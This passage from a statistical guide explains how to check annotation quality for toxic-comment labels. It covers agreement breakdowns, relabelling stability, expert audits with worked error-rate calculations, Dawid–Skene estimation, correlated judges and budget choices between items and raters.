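Reading disputed comments is an unreliable way to tell these sources apart. In *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025), two postdoctoral researchers sorted items into ambiguous, subjective and straightforward, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 across four tasks. A team should therefore treat its first sorting as provisional and look for firmer evidence. Harvey and colleagues suggest giving annotators a "cannot be labelled" option, which helps separate impossible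 items from unclear instructions. They also suggest having annotators relabel some items later, which helps separate ambiguity from subjectivity.

Some ambiguity can be caught before labelling starts. One interviewee had asked raters who knew the relevant theory to score every proposed label for clarity, brevity, practicality and fit with the theory.

### Breaking the agreement figure down

Overall agreement can be high even when annotators hardly agree on part of the data. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes four annotators who rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Overall alpha was 0.786, close to the strictest common threshold. It was 0.794 for replies that tried to answer the question, but only 0.097 for evasive ones, which made up about half the data. The overall figure stayed high because the annotators agreed that evasive replies were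 generally incoherent, but they did not reliably agree on which evasive replies were more coherent than others.

Artstein compares this to two people guessing the weights of elephants and mice. They may agree no better than chance about which of two elephants, or which of two mice, is heavier, but their overall agreement will be nearly perfect because both know that elephants are heavier than mice. A team whose comments come from several forums should therefore calculate agreement separately for each forum.

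It should also do so for each label, by merging all the others. The earlier table of 100 comments labelled "none", "insult" or "threat" already supplied two of these kappas. With the third and the confidence intervals added, they are:

| Label against all others | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.68 to 0.92 |
| Insult | 0.29 | 0.08 to 0.49 |
| Threat | 0.38 | 0.15 to 0.60 |

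The intervals are too wide to tell whether the annotators found insults or threats harder to label, so a team would need more than 100 comments to find out.

Agreement can also differ between pairs of annotators, as it did in Pastor and Oostdijk's project. In another project that Artstein describes, alpha was 0.708 for all five annotators together but ranged from 0.593 to 0.801 for individual pairs.

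The usual way to get a confidence interval is to resample the items many times and recalculate the coefficient each time. The interval shows how much the coefficient depends on the choice of items, but not how much it would change with different annotators. Artstein points out that resampling the annotators in the same way would not help, because it would sometimes compare an annotator with herself.

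The team should then look for patterns in the disagreements. Reidsma and Carletta suggest taking only the items the annotators disagreed on and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. If the disagreements are random, it should not. But if one annotator tends to label rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other labels both types correctly, the two annotators' labels will be related.

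This test needs an adjustment because two annotators never give a disputed item the same label. With only two labels, "toxic" from A always means "not toxic" from B, so an ordinary test would find a perfect relationship even in random disputes. With three or more labels, the team should compare the counts with those expected when matching labels are impossible, a standard known as quasi-independence. With two labels, it can check whether one annotator chose "toxic" in most of the disputes. If A and B are equally strict, A should have chosen "toxic" in about 500 of the 1,000 disputes, give or take 31. A count of 600 would mean that A labels items "toxic" more readily than B does.

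Artstein objects that the simulation behind this advice used artificial errors, so it showed only that patterned disagreement could mislead a classifier, not that it does so in real projects. The test is still worth running because it needs no new labels. But finding no pattern doesn't prove that the data is sound. Reidsma and Carletta note that the sample may be too small to reveal a pattern that a classifier could learn, and mistakes that both annotators make never appear among the disagreements.

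### Asking the same people again

Few teams check whether an annotator gives the same label when shown the same item again. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 papers that reported this check among more than 80,000 in the main computational linguistics archive. When Harvey and colleagues raised the idea with one interviewee, he said he didn't know that it had ever been done.

The interval between the two rounds matters, because people may remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues waited two weeks. They cite a 2010 study in which annotators became steadily less consistent as the interval grew from a week to a month. They propose reading the results together with ordinary agreement:

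| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotators repeat their own labels** | Differing but stable views | Straightforward items |
| **Annotators change their own labels** | Ambiguous or difficult items, or poor work | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

A small calculation explains the reasoning. Suppose that A calls a certain comment toxic with probability p each time, and B does so with probability q. If every answer is independent, then

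average agreement with oneself − agreement with each other = (p − q)²

The difference is 0 if both annotators are unsure, because p and q are then equal, and 1 if A always says "toxic" and B never does. It can't be negative under these assumptions. So if annotators agree with each other more than with their own earlier labels, something probably changed both of them between the rounds. They may have adopted the same shortcut, or a news event may have changed how they read a phrase.

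Abercrombie and colleagues tried this with 16 crowdworkers on four tasks, including detecting offensive language and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on 66.7% of items and with themselves on 74.2%. If the model above is roughly right, about three quarters of the disagreement between people came from individuals being inconsistent with themselves. The researchers had chosen items that earlier annotators disagreed on, so labels for ordinary items would probably be more stable.

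The experiment did not confirm that the table can separate subjective items from ambiguous ones. Items that the two postdoctoral researchers called subjective, ambiguous or straightforward did not differ significantly in either kind of agreement. The researchers barely agreed with each other on these categories, so the problem may lie in their categorization rather than in the table. For now, the table can suggest what to investigate, but it can't establish the cause of a disagreement.

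It also can't detect a mistake that annotators make consistently. The two annotators who judged toxicity by swear words would agree with each other and with themselves, so the comments they labeled would end up among the straightforward items.

### Auditing a random sample

To find stable mistakes, the team needs a judgement that doesn't come from its annotators. Eight of the ten people Harvey and colleagues interviewed looked over some finished labels to see whether they passed the "sniff test", but these checks were informal and nobody published the results. In a systematic audit, the team draws a random sample of labelled comments, and an expert relabels them with more time and context than the annotators had, without seeing the existing labels.

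In the example, the expert checks 200 agreed comments and 200 disputed ones:

| | Comments | Checked | Wrong labels found | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 9,000 | 200 | 12 (6%) | 540 |
| Disputed, then settled | 1,000 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 300 |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 72 | 840 (8.4%) |

The expert rejected 18% of the checked labels, but this is not the error rate of the dataset, because half of the sample came from the disputed tenth. Each group has to count in proportion to its size, which gives 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 30% = 8.4%. The 95% margin of error is

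1.96 × √(0.9² × 0.06 × 0.94 / 200 + 0.1² × 0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points either way. Disputed comments are five times as likely to be wrong, but there are nine times as many agreed ones. About 64% of all the errors (540 of 840) are therefore in comments on which the annotators agreed. That share is uncertain too, by about 13 points either way.

Suppose the team had instead sent the expert only the disputed comments. Even if the expert had reread all 1,000 and corrected every mistake, 540 errors would have remained in the other 9,000. The team would have paid for more than twice as many expert judgements and still missed most of the errors.

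The audit also shows that both annotators were wrong on about 5.4% of all comments. Exactly one was wrong on the 10% where they disagreed, so their average error rate was about 10.4%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1.1% of comments. The excess of 4.3 points is the covariance c in the shared-error formula from the section on thresholds, and it could not be detected from the kappa of 0.80.

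Equal samples help the team study the disputes, but a different split would estimate the overall error rate more precisely. Checking 330 agreed comments and 70 disputed ones would have cut the margin to about 2.5 points for the same money. Whatever the split, the expert should record why each label was wrong. If most of the 12 errors in agreed comments are polite threats, the team can search for similar comments and relabel them, which is much cheaper than checking all 9,000.

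### Estimating each annotator's errors

The Dawid–Skene algorithm, which Explosion's labelling workflow uses, can also show what kinds of mistakes each annotator makes. It assumes that every comment has one true label and estimates each annotator's error rate separately for each true label. For example, an annotator might miss 40% of toxic comments but wrongly flag only 5% of harmless ones.

Estimating error rates this way requires at least three annotators. With two annotators and two labels, there are four possible pairs of labels. Their shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide only three independent figures, but the model has five unknowns (the share of toxic comments and two error rates per annotator). With three annotators, there are seven independent figures and seven unknowns. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that three annotators are enough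 if their labels are informative and their errors are independent. The team in the example therefore has a third annotator label 1,000 comments. It chooses them at random from all 10,000 because the disputed comments would not be typical.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two calculations that the algorithm alternates between. The first works out how likely each true label is, given the current error rates. Suppose that 20% of comments are toxic. Annotator A catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless comments, while B and C each catch 60% and wrongly flag 5%. A calls a comment toxic, and B and C do not. The two possibilities have these weights:

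toxic: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288

not toxic: 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0144

The comment is therefore toxic with probability 0.0288 / (0.0288 + 0.0144), or about 67%, although the majority voted the other way.

The second calculation updates the error rates. This comment counts as 0.67 of a toxic comment that B missed and 0.33 of a harmless one that B labelled correctly. Adding up such fractions over all comments gives B's new error rates.

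This can be much better than counting votes when annotators miss one label more often than the other. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve annotators and three labels per item. The algorithm recovered 88.1% of the true labels, while majority voting recovered 79.4%. But two of the annotators deliberately gave bad answers. In a version without them, where errors did not depend on the true label, the algorithm's advantage was only 3 to 3.5 percentage points.

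The calculation multiplies the annotators' probabilities, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the true label. Suppose half of all comments are toxic and three annotators, each 80% accurate, all call a comment toxic. If their errors are independent, the odds that the comment is toxic are 0.8³ to 0.2³, or 64 to 1, which is a probability of 98.5%. If all three copied the same chatbot, their labels are only one piece of evidence and the true probability is 80%, but the calculation would still give 98.5%.

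More annotators don't necessarily fix this. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, prove that there are cases where every judge does better than chance but a method that assumes independence keeps getting a fixed share of items wrong, however many judges vote. In those cases, the judges sometimes all lean the wrong way together, and the method takes their agreement as strong evidence. The researchers also built a model that estimates how strongly each pair of judges is linked, and compared three ways of combining labels from six language models:

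| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Model with linked judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary correct? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

The best model learned from 1,000 to 3,000 items on each task, though it didn't need their correct labels. A team with fewer items can at least check whether two annotators still tend to err together after the algorithm has estimated the true labels, as Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend. This check can fail in the worst case, as in the earlier example of two models that always gave the same answer. The algorithm estimated that neither model made any errors, so there were none to compare. Comparing the two models' mistakes on the audited comments avoids this problem.

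The assumption of one true label can also fail. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the algorithm to safety ratings of chatbot conversations and found that it treated legitimate minority views as incompetence. A team collecting opinions should skip this step.

### Testing against an outside outcome

Unlike the earlier checks, which compare labels with other labels, the last step is to train a model on the labels and test whether it predicts something that no annotator produced, such as whether the recipient of a comment reported it or blocked its sender. A model that only has to predict more labels by the same annotators can succeed by repeating their mistakes. Accuracy on that test is therefore not enough to show that labels are valid, although two of the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed felt that labels are valid if they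 can be used to build an accurate model.

The result is easiest to interpret next to that of a simple alternative, such as a list of swear words. Suppose recipients reported 100 of 2,000 new comments. The model selects the 200 comments it rates most toxic, and the list also selects 200. If the model's selection includes 60 of the reported comments and the list's includes 30, the labels contain something useful beyond swearing. If both include 30, the team may have paid for 20,000 labels that a word list could have supplied.

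Outside outcomes are also flawed. Many people never report threats, and some report comments they merely disagree with, so even perfect labels would not predict reports perfectly. Harvey and colleagues recommend specifying the prediction task clearly or registering it in advance, which also prevents a team from trying several outcomes and presenting the most favorable one.

### Experts who make mistakes

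An expert's mistakes can distort an audit considerably, because most of the labels being checked are right. If the expert in the example is wrong on 3% of comments, independently of the annotators, then only about 3.2% of the agreed labels are wrong, not 6%, and about half of the 12 apparent errors are the expert's own. The estimate for the whole dataset then falls from 8.4% to 5.7%.

A second expert can correct for much of this. The team gives the second expert the 72 comments on which the first expert and the existing labels differed, mixed with 72 on which they agreed, so that the second expert can't tell which are which. This takes 144 more judgements. The team includes comments on which they agreed because the first expert may sometimes have made the same mistake as the annotators.

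For questions on which experts disagree, the team can compare annotators with a group of experts instead of relying on one person. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* recommends making this comparison with the ratio that Wong and colleagues used to compare cities. Suppose kappa is 0.40 among ordinary annotators, 0.60 among experts, and 0.35 between the two groups. The ratio is 0.35 / √(0.40 × 0.60) = 0.71, which estimates how strongly the two groups' average labels correlate.

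The post defends this by analogy with physics. Physicists have no answer key for the speed of light, but they can measure it from the apparent motion of one of Jupiter's moons or with lasers. The match between such different methods is a reason to trust both. The argument is weaker for labels if the experts trained the annotators or wrote their guidelines, because both groups may then share a misunderstanding.

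### What an audit costs and how people could game it

If an expert judgement costs ten times as much as an ordinary label, the 400 checks in the example cost as much as 4,000 labels, or a fifth of the original budget. This is a lot for a small project, but the cost hardly grows with the size of the dataset. For a million comments with the same error rates, 400 checks would still give a margin of 3 points. A small audit is also much better than none. If 6% of agreed labels are wrong, checking 50 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Greater precision is expensive, since a margin of 1 point would take about 2,600 checks even with the best split.

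A set of measures is harder to game than one, but it can still be gamed. Annotators who follow a keyword rule score well on stability and on agreement for every label and every pair of annotators. If annotators copy the same source, the Dawid–Skene algorithm will rate them highly. A fixed audit sample also becomes less useful each time the team uses it. Annotators may learn to recognise its comments, as they can with gold questions, and managers may adjust the guidelines until those comments are labelled correctly.

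Luck can have the same effect without any dishonesty, as with the ten guideline drafts in the first section. If ten versions all produce 6% errors and the team checks each on the same 200 comments, the lowest measured error rate will be below 6%.

A hidden, changing sample prevents most of this. The team draws the sample at random after annotators have submitted their labels, so nobody can take extra care over the comments that will be checked. The most direct way to get a better result is then to label more comments the way the expert would. Annotators could still learn the expert's personal tastes, and a manager could still choose a lenient expert. Both are harder if the team changes experts from time to time and someone outside the team chooses them.

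### More items or more raters per item

With a fixed budget, a team has to choose between labelling more items and collecting more labels for each. If it wants only an overall average, such as the share of comments that people find toxic, one label per item is best. Let there be N items with K labels each, and B = N × K labels in total. The variance of the average is

V_items / N + V_raters / (N × K) = K × V_items / B + V_raters / B

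where V_items measures how much items differ and V_raters how much people differ on the same item. The second term depends only on the budget, but the first grows with K. If the team wants to know how opinion divides on each comment, however, one label is useless. When 30% of people find a comment toxic, the share among five raters has a standard error of 20 points, and the share among 100 raters has one of less than 5.

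Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology examined the same choice for comparing two AI models. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings. Model A answered in the same proportions as people, while model B's proportions were slightly off. The researchers looked for the smallest number of ratings that would show with statistical significance that A was better. They measured success either by how often a model matched the majority label or by how closely it matched the full range of answers. With a moderate gap between the models, three of the datasets gave these results:

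| Dataset | Matching the majority: total ratings, raters per item | Matching the range of answers: total ratings, raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| Offensiveness across 21 countries | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |

Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten may be necessary. The table suggests that three to five can also be too many, since one or two were enough when only the majority label mattered. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also supports fewer ratings per item, since rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

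The figures for the range of answers warrant some caution because a thousand ratings at 120 per item cover only about eight comments. Eight real comments can't represent sarcasm, threats, slang and everything else a model has to handle, though eight may be enough to tell two simulated models apart. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test their results on newly collected data.

The simulator also treated ratings of different items as unrelated, though in practice the same person rates many items and brings the same habits to each. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. When the researchers kept those batches together, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for the majority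 label and doubled for several other measures. A team should therefore spread its budget over many people as well as many items.

For an audit, these results favour getting one expert judgement on each of many comments and a second judgement on a smaller subset of them. A team that also cares about differences of opinion can collect ten or more ratings on a random subset and one or two on the rest.

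### A reporting template

A team can report its checks in a table like this one, filled in for the example:

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and guidelines | Filter for toxic comments; annotators applied a written policy, published with the data |
| Annotators | Two trained people working separately, without model suggestions |
| Agreement before any discussion | Kappa 0.80 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.81) on all 10,000 comments; coefficient chosen in advance |
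| Use of each label | A called 51% of comments toxic, B 49% |
| Disputed items | 1,000, settled by a senior colleague; A had chosen "toxic" in 600 |
| Main causes of disputes | Guidelines did not cover quoted insults |
| Stability | Annotators repeated 91% of their labels on 200 comments after two weeks |
| Audit | Expert did not see the labels; 12 of 200 agreed and 60 of 200 disputed comments wrong; 8.4% overall, plus or minus 3 points |
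| Check on the expert | Second expert relabelled 144 of the audited comments; results published with the data |
| Individual error rates | Estimated from 1,000 random comments with a third label; all individual labels published |
| Outside test | Model found 60 of 100 reported comments; a swear-word list found 30 |
| Known weaknesses | Annotators often missed polite threats |
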